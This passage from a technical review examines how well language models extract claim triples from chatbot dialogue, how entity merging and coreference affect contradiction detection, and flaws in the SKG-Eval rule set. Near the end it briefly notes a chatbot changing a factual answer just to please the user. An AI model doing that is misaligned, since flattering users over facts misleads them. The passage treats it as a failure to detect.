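|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 51.14 | 77.27 | 55.68 | 68.18 |
| mBERT | 45.45 | 76.14 | 50.00 | 81.82 |
| ALBERT | 27.27 | 48.86 | 36.36 | 57.95 |
| Llama 3.2 | 12.50 | 45.45 | 21.59 | 36.36 |
| spaCy patterns | 11.36 | 42.05 | 38.64 | 23.86 |
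| Stanford OpenIE | 0.00 | 47.73 | 7.95 | 27.27 |

The grammar's lead doesn't mean much, because the grammar was the only extractor that Vossen and colleagues tuned to this test set. They describe its score as a ceiling. They call these figures precision, but the percentages only work out if the total includes statements for which an extractor produced no triple. Llama produced no triple for 30 of the 88 statements. It got 11 right, which is 12.5% of all the statements but 19% of the 58 for which it produced a triple.

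The version published in 2025 tests seven models. Qwen2.5 does best, scoring 54.02% on whole triples and 73.18% on their separate parts. If the test set is still about the same size, Qwen2.5 gets only two or three more statements right than the grammar. But Qwen2.5 is a general language model, so its score is much more encouraging for extraction than the grammar's was.

Results on three-turn exchanges were far worse. The preprint tests only the two models trained on conversations and reports results for the better one, mBERT. It averaged 3.29% for whole triples across seven test sets, which works out to 17 correct items out of 537. On the coreference set it scored 1.28%, or one item out of 78.

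Across all seven sets, mBERT got 68.24% of subjects, 25.97% of objects and 17.87% of relations right. Multiplying the three gives 3.2%, almost exactly the score for whole triples and about what one would expect if the errors in each part were unrelated. Subjects were the easiest because most are "I" or "you". Accuracy on subjects fell to 29.49% where coreference was involved.

The scores for polarity and certainty are higher, at about 66%, but they barely vary. They are exactly 66.67% on five of the seven test sets and within a point of that on the other two. A program that always gave the same default values could produce this pattern, so the scores are weak evidence that mBERT recognised denials or doubt.

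A store can't work with only 3% of the claims. However, mBERT is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots, and the researchers picked the test fragments by hand to include difficult features. The conversations were also between people, and a chatbot's replies may be easier to process if they are in full sentences. The researchers didn't test Llama on the multi-turn fragments, and on single turns they gave it no earlier dialogue and did no prompt engineering. The abstract of the 2025 version says only that multi-turn scores were "significantly lower" than single-turn scores.

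### How exact matching lowers the scores

Part of the problem is the scoring. If a triple only counts as correct when it matches the answer key word for word, a program can capture a sentence's meaning perfectly and still score zero. The preprint lists the relation in "Bob might be from England" as "be-from" in the main text and "might-be-from" in the appendix.

Llama had a particular disadvantage because its prompt included an instruction to remove words such as "can" and "might" from relations, but the answer key includes relations such as "can-sing" and "might-come". Under exact matching, Llama would lose marks for following that instruction.

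Results on small sets of statements about single topics also suggest that the matching was strict. On 24 statements about activities, all six extractors scored zero for relations and therefore for whole triples, although the grammar got 91.67% of the subjects right and the spaCy patterns got 75% of both subjects and objects. All six also scored zero for whole triples on 34 statements about family and friends. On 13 statements about locations, the grammar scored 100% and the other five extractors scored zero. Those five probably worded the relations differently from the answer key, since it is unlikely that they extracted the wrong relation from every statement.

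In *Towards Structured Knowledge*, Nandini, Koch and Schönfeld (2025) directly measured how exact matching affects scores, though they used trade agreements rather than dialogue. They compared triples from Llama 3.1 70B with 100 triples written by an expert. With the best prompt, F1 was 0.49 under exact matching and 0.57 when triples with a similar meaning also counted. Exact matching therefore lowered F1 by eight points, a substantial difference but too small to make a good extractor look poor. They also found that the model didn't handle coreference well enough.

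Papaluca and colleagues found that models score much higher when they see examples of the expected format. On WebNLG, GPT-4 scored 0.007 without examples, 0.156 with two fixed examples and 0.510 with five examples similar to the sentence in question. GPT-2 XL, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 0.517 with the same help, so the benchmark largely measures a model's ability to copy the annotators' habits, more than its understanding of English.

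More lenient scoring also has risks for contradiction checking. "Opens at 9 am" and "opens at 10 am" are very similar in meaning by most automatic measures, so a lenient scorer might accept one in place of the other and miss an error that would hide a contradiction or create a false one. A better test would ignore how relations are worded but be strict about names, numbers, polarity and speakers.

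### Results from newer studies

*From “Strings” to “Things” for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (Dasgupta, Spadea and Seneviratne, 2026) tested seven small open models on ReDial, a collection of 11,348 conversations in which people recommend films to each other. The models had to extract triples such as (User, likes, Up) from whole conversations, using a short fixed list of relations that covered whether the user liked a film, had seen it, or had it suggested to them.

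Gemma 3 12B with five examples in the prompt had the best result, an F1 of 0.66, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.52. It scored highest on likes and dislikes (0.75 F1) and lowest on who had suggested a film (0.50). Identifying who suggested a film can require tracking the conversation over many turns, which is a milder version of the problem in Rook's meeting.

Precision of 0.90 is encouraging, because most of the triples that enter the store are correct. The recall is more worrying. If an extractor finds each claim independently with probability 0.52, it finds both of the claims that contradict each other only 27% of the time. However, some of the missed triples were only implied, and a store restricted to explicit statements should leave those out anyway.

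More examples or a larger model didn't always help. With ten examples, F1 fell below 0.01 for all seven models. Dasgupta and colleagues think the models were overfitting to the examples, but near-zero scores from every model look more like a technical fault, such as prompts that were too long. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 0.17 with five examples, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 0.36. These are Qwen3's base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so their results are weak evidence of how well a modern chatbot model would do.

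Dasgupta and colleagues also used the triples to train a small film recommender. It did better with triples from Gemma 3 1B than with those from the 12B model. The 1B model had lower precision (0.74) but slightly higher recall (0.54). Favouring recall also makes sense for a contradiction checker, because a second check can remove wrong reports but can't recover missed contradictions.

DialogRE is an older test, made up of 1,788 dialogues from the sitcom *Friends* annotated with 36 types of relation. *Dialogue-Based Multi-Dimensional Relationship Extraction from Novels* (2025) still calls it a widely used benchmark. It is easier because the model is given the subject and object, as two names or phrases from the dialogue, and only has to identify how they are related. Finding the subject and object is a large part of the work of building a store of triples.

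Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Dialogue Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on 100 of these dialogues. It scored 58.9 F1 when they asked it to name the relation, and 74.9 when they asked separately whether each possible relation was true. The second method can take 36 questions for every pair. LLaMA-7B reached 79.0 after they trained it on the dataset.

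Li and colleagues also scored the models on the first part of each dialogue, stopping once the necessary information had appeared. This is closer to what a live checker does. The best earlier model, HiDialog, fell from 77.1 to 68.2, but LLaMA-7B fell only from 79.0 to 77.9. So a larger language model seems much better at updating a store turn by turn.

LLaMA-7B's error rate varied widely between relations. It got only 4.3% of alternative names wrong (such as "Pheebs" for another speaker), the most common relation, but 35.9% of parents and 50% of negative impressions. Rook cites research showing that real conversation contains more hedges and vague language than *Friends* scripts do, so accuracy may be lower on ordinary speech.

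Scores are much higher when the output is a short sentence. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of long conversations between users and AI assistants, with about 15,000 facts that a memory system should record as plain text. Systems are scored on recall and on the accuracy of what they write down (*Beyond Static Summarization*, 2026). *MemReader* (2026) reports a recall of 96.57% and an F1 of 98.21% for a 4-billion-parameter model on the shorter version of the benchmark.

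These figures aren't comparable with the scores for triples, because the conversations, facts and scoring all differ. The facts are mainly about the user, whereas a contradiction checker needs the chatbot's own claims. But the figures suggest that a small model can find most of the relevant information in a long conversation when it doesn't have to fit what it finds into three fields.

Nobody appears to have published a score for a current frontier model on extracting complete triples from multi-turn dialogue. Rook's Gemini example comes closest. Today's models would almost certainly do far better than mBERT's 3%, but anyone building a claim store needs to know whether they would miss 5% of a chatbot's claims or 30%, and nobody seems to have measured that.

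### Triples or short sentences

A designer can also store each claim as a short sentence with its speaker and turn. VISTA, for example, breaks replies into separate claims before checking them. A sentence keeps details that a triple drops. Each of these invented statements becomes the same bare triple, (Harbour Museum, opens at, 10 am):

| Statement | What the triple leaves out |
|---|---|
| "In winter, the museum opens at 10 am" | The season |
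| "If it snows, the museum opens at 10 am" | The condition |
| "The museum opens at 10 am for school groups" | Who the time applies to |
| "The museum opens at 10 am because the first ferry gets in at 9.45" | The reason |

The store already contains 9 am from turn 1, so a program that compares bare triples will report a contradiction in all four cases. Only the statement about the ferry contradicts the earlier claim. Leaving out the reason does no harm at first, but if the chatbot later says there are no ferries before noon, the program will miss that contradiction.

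One solution is to attach more information to the triple. *Wikontic* (2025) prompts the model for qualifiers, each with its own relation and object. The winter opening time could have the qualifier (season, winter), and the time for school groups could have (applies to, school groups). Conditions are harder to attach, since "if it snows" is almost a claim in itself. Each qualifier also adds something the program must compare. To check a claim about winter against one about December, the program needs the information that December is in winter, at least in Europe.

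An extractor that writes claims as sentences still has to interpret the dialogue, for example by turning "it opens at 10" into "The Harbour Museum opens at 10 am". But it doesn't have to choose a standard name for the relation, which the extractors in the Vossen study got wrong most often.

Claims recorded as sentences are also easy to get wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike, but the memory system records "Dislikes parrots" instead of "Likes parrots". The format didn't cause this error, since a system could make the same mistake when recording a triple.

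The main advantage of triples is that ordinary code can search and compare them. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that removing a duplicate triple is trivial, while merging several text summaries without repetition takes another model call. A simple search can also find everything the chatbot has said about the museum's opening time if the claims are triples with consistent names. With sentences, the program has to search by similarity of meaning and then use a model to check whether the results conflict. But Chen and colleagues warn that graph structures make memory systems harder to manage and more prone to errors.

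A sensible compromise is to store both the triple and the full sentence. The program can use the triple to find earlier claims about the same subject and relation, then give the two sentences to a model or a person to judge whether they contradict each other. In the museum example, the triples would bring together the 9 am claim and the one about snow, and the sentences would show that they are compatible. Storing both adds little work, because the extractor can write them in the same call. Finding the earlier claim still depends on both claims using the same name for the museum.

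## How merging names across turns changes the result

A program can extract every claim correctly and still miss a contradiction if it files the conflicting claims under different names. If it files the claim from turn 4 of the museum conversation under "museum" instead of "Harbour Museum", it finds no earlier opening time to compare with 10 am and reports no contradiction.

Merging too much creates false contradictions. Suppose that in turn 8 the visitor asks about the Railway Museum, and the chatbot answers, "The museum opens at 11." If the program files this claim under the Harbour Museum, it wrongly reports that 11 am contradicts both 9 am and 10 am.

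One mistake can both hide a real contradiction and create a false one. If the chatbot had given the Railway Museum's opening time as 11 in turn 3, the program might take "it" in turn 4 to mean that museum. It would then miss the real conflict between 9 and 10 and report a false one between 11 and 10.

The number of pairs affected by a naming error grows quickly with the number of claims. Ten claims about one museum make 45 pairs. If the program splits the claims evenly between two names, it compares only 20 of those pairs and misses the other 25. If it wrongly merges two museums with five claims each, it adds 25 pairs that it should not compare.

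It makes sense to merge names fairly generously, as long as the store keeps the original names in each claim so that the program can undo a merge. This is because a second checker can dismiss false reports but can't recover missed pairs.

### Pronouns, spelling and coreference

The easiest step is to replace "I" and "you" with the speakers' names. A few lines of code can do this, but they will get some sentences wrong, such as "You can buy tickets at the door", where "you" means visitors in general.

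To handle leftover pronouns, Shil and Samui's conflict check skips any entry whose name is a generic word such as "i", "you", "this" or "thing". This prevents false conflicts between two unrelated things that the chatbot called "this", but claims stored under such names can't be used to find contradictions.

Next, a program can do simple text clean-up, such as changing capitals to lower case, removing stray spaces, dropping "the" and expanding known abbreviations. These changes give "The Harbour Museum" and "harbour museum" the same name, but they don't match "museum" on its own to either. Looser matching that tolerates a different letter or two would catch the American spelling "Harbor Museum", but it would also wrongly merge "Gate 1" with "Gate 2".

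Another method, which takes more compute, is to resolve coreference before extraction. A language model rewrites the conversation so that every mention of a thing uses its full name, and the extractor works from the rewritten text.

*CORE-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) uses this method to build knowledge graphs from US court cases about human smuggling, where the same man might appear under his full name, his surname, "the defendant" and "the driver". Meher and colleagues prompt the model to replace such mentions and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The model goes through the text once for each of seven types of thing, starting with people and then places. They argue that handling all seven at once would divide the model's attention and lead it to confuse the types. For instance, "the van" could be a vehicle or the place where migrants are held.

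Their system then cuts the rewritten text into overlapping chunks of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and extracts triples from each. Rewriting first helps because a chunk from late in the document may not contain the full name.

Meher and Domeniconi (2025), in *Inside CORE-KG*, tested how much the coreference step contributes. They ran four versions of the system, all using Llama 3.3 70B, on 20 cases of about 2,000 words each. For each graph, they measured the share of entries that were duplicates, such as "I-35" alongside "Interstate Highway 35", and the share that were noise, such as the names of courts. Software suggested possible duplicates based on spelling, and an expert reviewed them.

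| Version | Duplicate entries | Noisy entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20.28% | 16.65% |
| Without coreference resolution | 26.01% | 17.37% |
| Without the custom extraction prompt | 21.15% | 28.86% |
| Without either | 30.53% | 27.43% |

Coreference resolution reduces duplicates. It lowered the duplicate rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points with the custom prompt and 9.4 points with the standard prompt. With the custom prompt, the rate fell in 16 of the 20 cases. In one case the graph shrank from 59 entries, 19 of them duplicates, to 32 entries with 4 duplicates. Coreference resolution made little difference to noise.

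Even so, about one in five entries in the full system was a duplicate. In that same case, "Blue Nissan Maxima" and "Vehicle" remained separate. The system's final merging step only joins entries with identical text and type, so it can't fix inconsistencies the language model leaves.

These figures also don't measure wrong merges. A model that gave everyone in a case the same name would produce no duplicate people, but its graph would be useless. The study therefore covers only missed merges, which hide contradictions from a checker. It also uses court opinions, which are carefully written by one author. Dialogue may be harder, as mBERT's very low coreference score suggests, although Llama 3.3 70B would surely do much better than mBERT.

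### Merging by similarity

A program can also compare names by meaning. An embedding model turns each name into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. Shil and Samui merge a new subject with an existing entry if their similarity is at least 0.80. This takes little compute because the embedding model is small enough to run without a graphics card.

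Two names can be close in meaning but refer to different things, such as "Harbour Museum" and "Harbour Museum café", which share most of their words. "That place by the ferry" could refer to the Harbour Museum even though the phrases have little in common. Raising the similarity threshold for merging makes wrong merges rarer and missed merges more common, and lowering it does the reverse.

A worked example in the same paper keeps "metabolic rate" and "metabolism" as separate, linked entries, even though their similarity is 0.88. The 0.80 rule would merge them if "metabolic rate" appeared as the subject of a new claim. Either choice is defensible, since people often use the two terms interchangeably, but a program has to either merge them or keep them separate.

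Shil and Samui also tested their system without merging. They scored whole conversations from MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations designed to be difficult for chatbots, and compared the scores with human ratings. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of scores rank the conversations in the same order. Without merging, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They removed or replaced eight components one at a time, and only replacing the contradiction rules changed the correlation more, by 0.09.

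Of the merging experiments described here, only this one measures a score for conversations, and the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is large enough to take seriously. But contradictions are only part of that score, which also rises when a reply is relevant and connects to earlier turns. If the program doesn't recognise "the museum" in turn 4 as the Harbour Museum, the reply seems to introduce something new, which can lower the score even when there is no contradiction. This could explain some of the drop.

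The experiment suggests that merging at 0.80 does more good than harm overall. It compares 0.80 only with no merging, so it doesn't show whether 0.80 is the best threshold. Even with merging, ambiguous names remained one of the two most common causes of failure in the full system, along with triples that captured only fragments of a claim.

### Letting a language model decide

A language model can compare names using context that a similarity score doesn't include. Checking every pair this way would take a lot of computation, so a program usually finds likely matches first and sends only those to the model.

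*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a memory system for assistants that talk to the same person over many sessions. A model reads each session and writes down the facts, along with a name and short description for each person, object, place or event. The program then looks for earlier entries with an embedding similarity of at least 0.60 or enough words in common. The threshold can be lower than 0.80 because a model makes the final decision about each candidate.

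The prompt instructs the model not to treat two things as the same just because they share a topic, an owner or a date, and to create a new entry if it can't reliably identify a match. This is sensible for a personal assistant, where mixing up a user's two friends would be embarrassing, but it makes missed merges more likely.

After the last session, the system reviews its earlier decisions. It groups the entries by topic, and a model rereads the original turns behind each group, merging entries that belong together and splitting those that don't. In one example, a man called Calvin buys a red sports car, has his Ferrari serviced and later buys a Ferrari. The correct count is two Ferraris, because the serviced car is the red one and the later purchase is a different car. Treating each mention as a new car would give three, and merging all the mentions would give one.

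Huang and colleagues tested this second look on the 1,540 questions they used from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations between two people. They started from the same first-pass entries and tried rebuilding them from either the stored facts or the original dialogue. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, as scored by an LLM judge:

| Entries | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
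|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 86.10% | 85.32% |
| Rebuilt from stored facts | 86.36% | 85.84% |
| Rebuilt from the original dialogue | 87.27% | 86.49% |

Rereading the dialogue gave the best results with both models, but the gain of 1.17 points is only 18 questions. If better merging caused the gain, it should be largest on questions that combine several pieces of evidence. Accuracy on these rose from 81.21% to 84.04% with Qwen, a gain of eight questions, but didn't change with GPT-4.1-mini. Rereading also corrects descriptions and recovers details that the first pass missed, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from fixing merges.

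Including the merged entries at all made a bigger difference. On questions that combine evidence, Qwen's accuracy was 84.04% with them and 76.95% without them. Part of this improvement came from the extra text, since accuracy was 81.21% when Huang and colleagues replaced the ten merged entries with 20 more individual facts. Organising information by the thing it describes therefore seems to add about three percentage points beyond the effect of the extra text.

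The improvement may not carry over to contradiction checking. The instructions for answering LoCoMo questions are to prefer the most recent memory if memories contradict each other. A system can therefore do well on this benchmark by using the chatbot's latest answer, but a contradiction checker has to detect that the answer changed.

Using a model to merge names can also hide contradictions. If the descriptions include opening times, the model may take 9 am and 10 am as evidence that there are two museums. It would then keep the claims apart because they conflict, and the program would miss the contradiction. One precaution is to leave disputed details such as opening times out of the descriptions when asking the model whether two entries are the same.

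The model could also write a summary that mentions only 10 am. To prevent this, a contradiction checker needs the rule in Huang and colleagues' prompt, which tells the model to keep incompatible accounts, with their speakers or dates, unless the dialogue explicitly resolves the conflict.

Matching, grouping and rereading accounted for about 55% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini read while building the memory. The rereading happens after the last session, so a program checking a live conversation would have to repeat it as new turns arrived.

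Another option is to link names to an outside database such as Wikidata, a free collection of facts in which every item has its own identifier. If a program links "the British Museum" and "the BM" to the same identifier, it can merge them safely, and it can keep two towns called Newport apart. But the program still has to work out from the conversation which museum "the museum" is. Many things people discuss with chatbots, such as a visitor's sister or the 2 pm tour on Thursday, have no entry. Linking is most useful for well-known people, places and organisations, and everything else needs another method.

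### Relations, units and dates

Relation names cause the same two errors. A program that treats "opens at" and "opening time" as different relations will miss contradictions between them, and one that merges "opens at" with "closes at" will report that a 9 am opening contradicts a 5 pm closing.

A program that uses open extraction can standardise the relation names afterwards. Meher and colleagues describe a framework by Zhang and others that extracts triples with free wording, defines a schema, and then gives equivalent relations a standard name. Definitions should help because short phrases are often ambiguous. For example, "runs" has different meanings in (museum, runs, tours) and (ferry, runs, hourly).

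Shil and Samui's program keeps the original relation names and compares the embeddings of the two relations whenever it checks a pair of claims. It reports different numbers as a conflict only if the relations have a similarity above 0.70. A bad match therefore affects one comparison without changing the stored claims. But opposites often have similar embeddings, because people use them in similar sentences. If "opens at" and "closes at" score above 0.70, the program can still wrongly report the two times as a conflict.

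Objects also need to be converted to a common form. A program that compares only the digits in "1 km" and "1,000 m" would find a false conflict. Ordinary code can handle most conversions, but some also depend on the relation. For example, "10" almost certainly means 10 a.m. in "the museum opens at 10" but probably means 10 p.m. in "the bar closes at 10".

Dates are harder because expressions such as "next month" depend on when someone said them. Huang and colleagues compared three approaches on the 321 LoCoMo questions about time:

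| How the system handles relative dates | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about dates | 80.06% | 78.82% |
| The model converts them while extracting facts | 81.93% | 84.74% |
| Fixed rules convert them first | 85.67% | 88.47% |

Fixed rules answered 12 more questions correctly than the model in both columns. The models got some simple dates wrong. In a session dated 14 August 2023, GPT-4.1-mini converted "next month" to August. In one dated 3 August 2023, Qwen converted "last week" to 27 August 2022. Both models are older or smaller than today's best, but there is little reason to use a language model for arithmetic that a calendar function gets right.

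The rules keep the original expression next to the date and leave vague phrases such as "a few weeks ago" unchanged. They also preserve the level of detail, so "last week" becomes a range of dates rather than an arbitrary day. This prevents false contradictions. If the chatbot says the museum reopened "last week" and later says it reopened on Tuesday, both claims can be true, but a program that had converted "last week" to Monday would report a conflict.

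### Splitting facts too finely

The more pieces a program divides a conversation into, the more names and dates it has to carry over correctly. Take the sentence "On Thursdays the museum opens at 10 and it stays open until 9 pm." A careless split produces "It stays open until 9 pm", which names neither the museum nor the day. Even if the program then works out that "it" is the museum, the day is still missing, so the claim will appear to contradict a normal closing time of 5 pm.

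Huang and colleagues tested how splitting facts affects question answering. Their system keeps each fact together with the context needed to understand it, even if that context comes from several turns. They split these facts into single sentences or had them rewritten as smaller "atomic" facts. When Qwen could read at most 2,000 tokens of this text, it answered 82.92% of questions correctly using the whole facts, 80.52% using the sentences and 78.83% using the atomic facts.

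Atomic facts sometimes worked better than whole facts for questions that combine several pieces of evidence. With a limit of 500 tokens, accuracy was 65.96% with atomic facts and 56.03% with whole facts, probably because an average of about 20 atomic facts fit within the limit, compared with four whole facts. The advantage disappeared at 3,000 tokens.

A triple is usually at least as small as an atomic fact, so these results suggest caution with claim stores, although the experiment didn't use triples or look for contradictions. Small units suit the search for a contradiction, which involves combining two pieces of evidence, but deciding whether the two conflict depends on context. This is another reason to store the full sentence with each triple. When the sentence isn't clear by itself, the program can use the surrounding turns.

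### An experiment that would count both errors

None of these experiments measures how many contradictions a program misses because it failed to merge two names for the same thing, or how many it falsely reports because it merged names for different things. A fairly simple experiment could measure both.

A test of how merging names affects the result would start with conversations in which annotators have marked every contradiction and identified what each name or pronoun refers to. Some contradictions should use different names for the same thing, such as "the Harbour Museum" and "that place by the ferry". The conversations should also include things with similar names but different properties, such as two museums or a museum and its café. Otherwise, a program could merge almost everything without lowering its score.

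The researchers would then run the same extractor and conflict check with unmerged names, names merged by the program, and names corrected by the annotators. Merging errors would account for any contradiction found with the corrected names but missed with the program's, and for any false report that appears with the program's names but not with the corrected ones. Comparing the program's names with the unmerged ones would show whether its merging improves the results. Repeating the test with hand-checked triples would show how much the results depend on extraction.

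With 400 real contradictions, a recall of about 80% would have a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large effect, but probably not to choose between thresholds of 0.80 and 0.82. Testing a wide range of thresholds, say from 0.60 to 0.95, would show how many more false reports come with each additional real contradiction found.

The two errors should be reported separately because a combined score can hide the difference. Suppose there are 100 real contradictions. A cautious program finds 60 and makes 10 false reports, while a generous one finds 85 and makes 56 false reports. Both have an F1 of about 0.71. If a second checker then removes nine in ten of the false reports and keeps all the real ones, the cautious program's F1 rises only to about 0.75, while the generous program's rises to 0.89.

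## Rule-based checks tested on constructed conversations

SKG-Eval, which Shil and Samui released in May 2026, combines extraction, merging and conflict checking in one program. It did better than language models acting as judges in every comparison they ran. But the tests favour it in several ways, and some of its rules don't match the paper's worked examples.

### Building the graph

A language model with 30 billion parameters, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, extracts the triples. Its prompt asks for explicit claims only, and each triple comes with six labels:

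- the type of the subject, such as person, organisation, time or number
- the type of the object, from the same list
- an importance between 0 and 1
- an attribute, such as effect, quantity or requirement
- a relation type, which is assertion, negated assertion, diagnosis, solution or elaboration
- whether the relation is exclusive or additive

The model assigns these labels to each triple separately, so it could mark "opens at" as exclusive in turn 1 of the museum conversation and additive in turn 4. Some rules apply only when both triples are marked exclusive, so one inconsistent label can cause the check to miss a contradiction.

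The program does not label each claim with its speaker. It would not need to if it read only the chatbot's replies, but in one of Shil and Samui's examples the stored claim comes from the user's message. A visitor who says "No, it opens at 10" could therefore make the chatbot appear to contradict itself.

After merging names, the program adds each triple to a graph. The subject and object become nodes, and the relation becomes a factual edge between them, labeled with the conversation turn it came from. The program also adds a "semantic" edge between two nodes if their embeddings have a similarity above 0.50. Semantic edges help measure whether a reply connects to the earlier conversation, but the contradiction check ignores them.

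### Choosing which claims to compare

When a new reply arrives, the program pairs each new factual edge at a node with every older factual edge at that node. If the chatbot has made five claims about the Harbour Museum and the new reply adds two, the program forms ten pairs.

Shil and Samui expect the number of claims at each node to stay small, so they expect the number of comparisons to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. That is reasonable for a conversation that moves between topics. In a long conversation about one museum, though, each new claim must be compared with more earlier ones, and the total number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length.

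The program leaves out claims whose only shared node is a generic word such as "I". It also quarantines any turn with an overall score below 0.40 and leaves out its claims. Quarantine is meant to keep poor material out of the graph, but it can also remove an entry that would reveal a contradiction, as can VISTA's filtering of unverified claims.

### The sequence of rules

For each pair, the program calculates the similarity between the two relations and between the two objects. It then applies the rules below in order and stops at the first conflict. If a guard in the third row applies, it skips the pair.

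| Rule | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one relation contains a word such as "not" or "no"; object similarity above 0.40; neither claim is a diagnosis, solution or elaboration | 0.95 |
| Opposites | The relations are opposites in a hand-made dictionary; object similarity above 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Guards | The claims differ in intent (for example, a statement and a piece of advice), the new claim is a diagnosis, solution or elaboration, or the relations or objects have almost nothing in common | Skip the pair |
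| Number mismatch | Relation similarity above 0.70; different numbers in the objects | 0.92 |
| Exclusive objects | Relation similarity above 0.85; object similarity below 0.35; both relations exclusive | 1 − object similarity |
| Exclusive objects of the same type | As above, but the objects have the same type and a similarity below 0.85 | 1 − object similarity, or 0.60 if that is higher |
| Drift | Relation similarity above 0.60; object similarity between 0.10 and 0.75 | 1 − object similarity if that similarity is below 0.40, otherwise 0.45 |

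The museum's two opening times are an easy case. Both claims use the relation "opens at", so there is no negation or pair of opposites to detect, and the guards should let the pair through. Because the relations are identical and the numbers are 9 and 10, the program reports a number mismatch with a confidence of 0.92.

Negation needs its own rule because embeddings handle it badly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the usual similarity measures depend mainly on topic, so two sentences can look alike even when one denies the other. For example, a program that relied on similarity alone could easily treat "there are tours in French" and "there are no tours in French" as a match.

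But the negation rule, as listed, doesn't require the two relations to be similar. Suppose the chatbot says that the museum sells tickets and later that it doesn't refund tickets. The relations are "sells" and "does not refund", and the object of both is "tickets". The rule would report a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95, its highest, although many museums sell tickets and don't refund them.

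The rules can also miss obvious contradictions, such as "the museum has a café" and "the museum lacks a café". Neither sentence contains a listed negation word. Unless "has" and "lacks" are in the dictionary of opposites, none of the later rules applies either, because the sentences contain no numbers and their objects are too similar to count as exclusive conflicts or drift.

The drift rule seems likely to cause the most false alarms. Claims about French and Spanish tours have the same relation, and the similarity of "French" and "Spanish" could well fall between 0.10 and 0.75. Shil and Samui mention an "exclusivity guard", which presumably stops the program from comparing additive relations this way. But their table of rules and the ordering in their appendix both omit it, so it isn't clear where it applies or whether it covers drift. The number rule has the same problem with tours that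 leave at 11 am and 2 pm.

The order of the rules also matters because the negation rule comes before the guard that separates statements from hypotheses. If the chatbot says the museum opens on Saturdays and later says it doesn't open on Saturdays when it snows, the negation rule can report a conflict before the guard has any effect.

### Changes requested by the user

A chatbot shouldn't be marked down for accepting a change the user asks for. In Shil and Samui's example, a user launches a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and asks what audience it would attract. The chatbot says young professionals who want an energetic start. The user then asks to change the slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind", and the chatbot describes an audience looking for a calm morning.

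Without a filter, the program could report a conflict between the two slogans, so it searches the user's message for words such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". If it classifies the message as a revision request, it finds the old claims that the request affects and leaves them out of the comparison.

The paper gives two versions of what happens next. In the main text, the filter is temporary and the old slogan stays in the graph. If the chatbot repeats the new slogan a turn later, without another request to change it, the program could compare the two slogans and report the conflict it had avoided. In the appendix, the program marks the old claim as deprecated by the user and excludes it from comparison, which would prevent this. The second version is better, provided the label lasts beyond the current turn.

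Keywords are a crude way to detect a revision. They miss "Make it salmon", which contains none of the listed words, and they wrongly flag "Do the ticket machines give change?", which contains one but doesn't ask for a revision. A false trigger does harm only if the program also picks the wrong claims to exclude, which could hide a real contradiction.

The filter also depends on the user asking for the change. If the chatbot corrects itself by saying, "Sorry, I got that wrong, it opens at 10", nothing in the user's message triggers the filter, so the program will probably report the correction as a contradiction.

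A more basic problem is that a user who can change a slogan still can't change a museum's opening time. If a visitor says, "You should update that, it opens at 10", and the chatbot simply agrees, the filter may keep the changed answer from being flagged. Changing an answer to please the user is one of the failures a contradiction checker most needs to catch.

### The breakfast example

Shil and Samui show how the scoring works in a four-turn conversation about nutrition. In turn 1 the chatbot says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism. In turn 4 it says that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate. The program stores these claims:

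- (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism)
- (skipping breakfast, has no effect, metabolic rate)

The two claims share a subject node, and their objects have a similarity of 0.88. Only the second claim's relation contains a negation word, so the negation rule reports a conflict with a confidence of 0.95.

The logic score for a turn is 1 minus the highest confidence among its conflicts. Here it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The program combines it with two other scores. Relevance measures how well the reply addresses the user's message (0.80 in this turn), and consistency measures how well the reply connects to the earlier conversation (1.00). With the standard weights, the total is

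0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615.

A turn passes with a total score of at least 0.60, so turn 4 would pass despite the contradiction. To prevent this, the program caps the total at 0.40 whenever the logic score is below 0.60. Turn 4 therefore gets 0.40 and fails.

For each conflict, the program also issues what Shil and Samui call a contradiction certificate, which contains the shared node, the new edge, the old edge, the rule and the confidence. In the breakfast example, someone can look up the two claims, see that the negation rule applied, and decide whether the rule flagged a real contradiction. The certificates are the most useful part of the system because they give people enough information to dismiss a false alarm.

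The result depends on how the extractor divides the sentence. It could just as naturally have produced (skipping breakfast, has, no effect on metabolic rate). The word "no" would then be in the object, which the negation rule doesn't check, so the program could miss the contradiction.

In turn 3, the chatbot says that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source, which has nothing to do with breakfast and doesn't contradict anything. Shil and Samui report mild drift, a logic score of 0.55 and a passing total. But 0.55 is below the gate of 0.60, so the program should have capped the total at 0.40 and failed the turn.

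The program shouldn't have found any drift. Both nodes in the new claim are new to the graph, so neither has an older edge for comparison, and the logic score should be 1. The table shows how much the choice matters. The score for the whole conversation is an average that gives later turns more weight, adjusted for whether the scores are rising or falling.

| Treatment of turn 3 | Logic score | Turn 3 total | Whole conversation |
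|---|---|---|---|
| No older edge to compare, so no drift | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| As Shil and Samui describe it | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Drift reported and the gate applied | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
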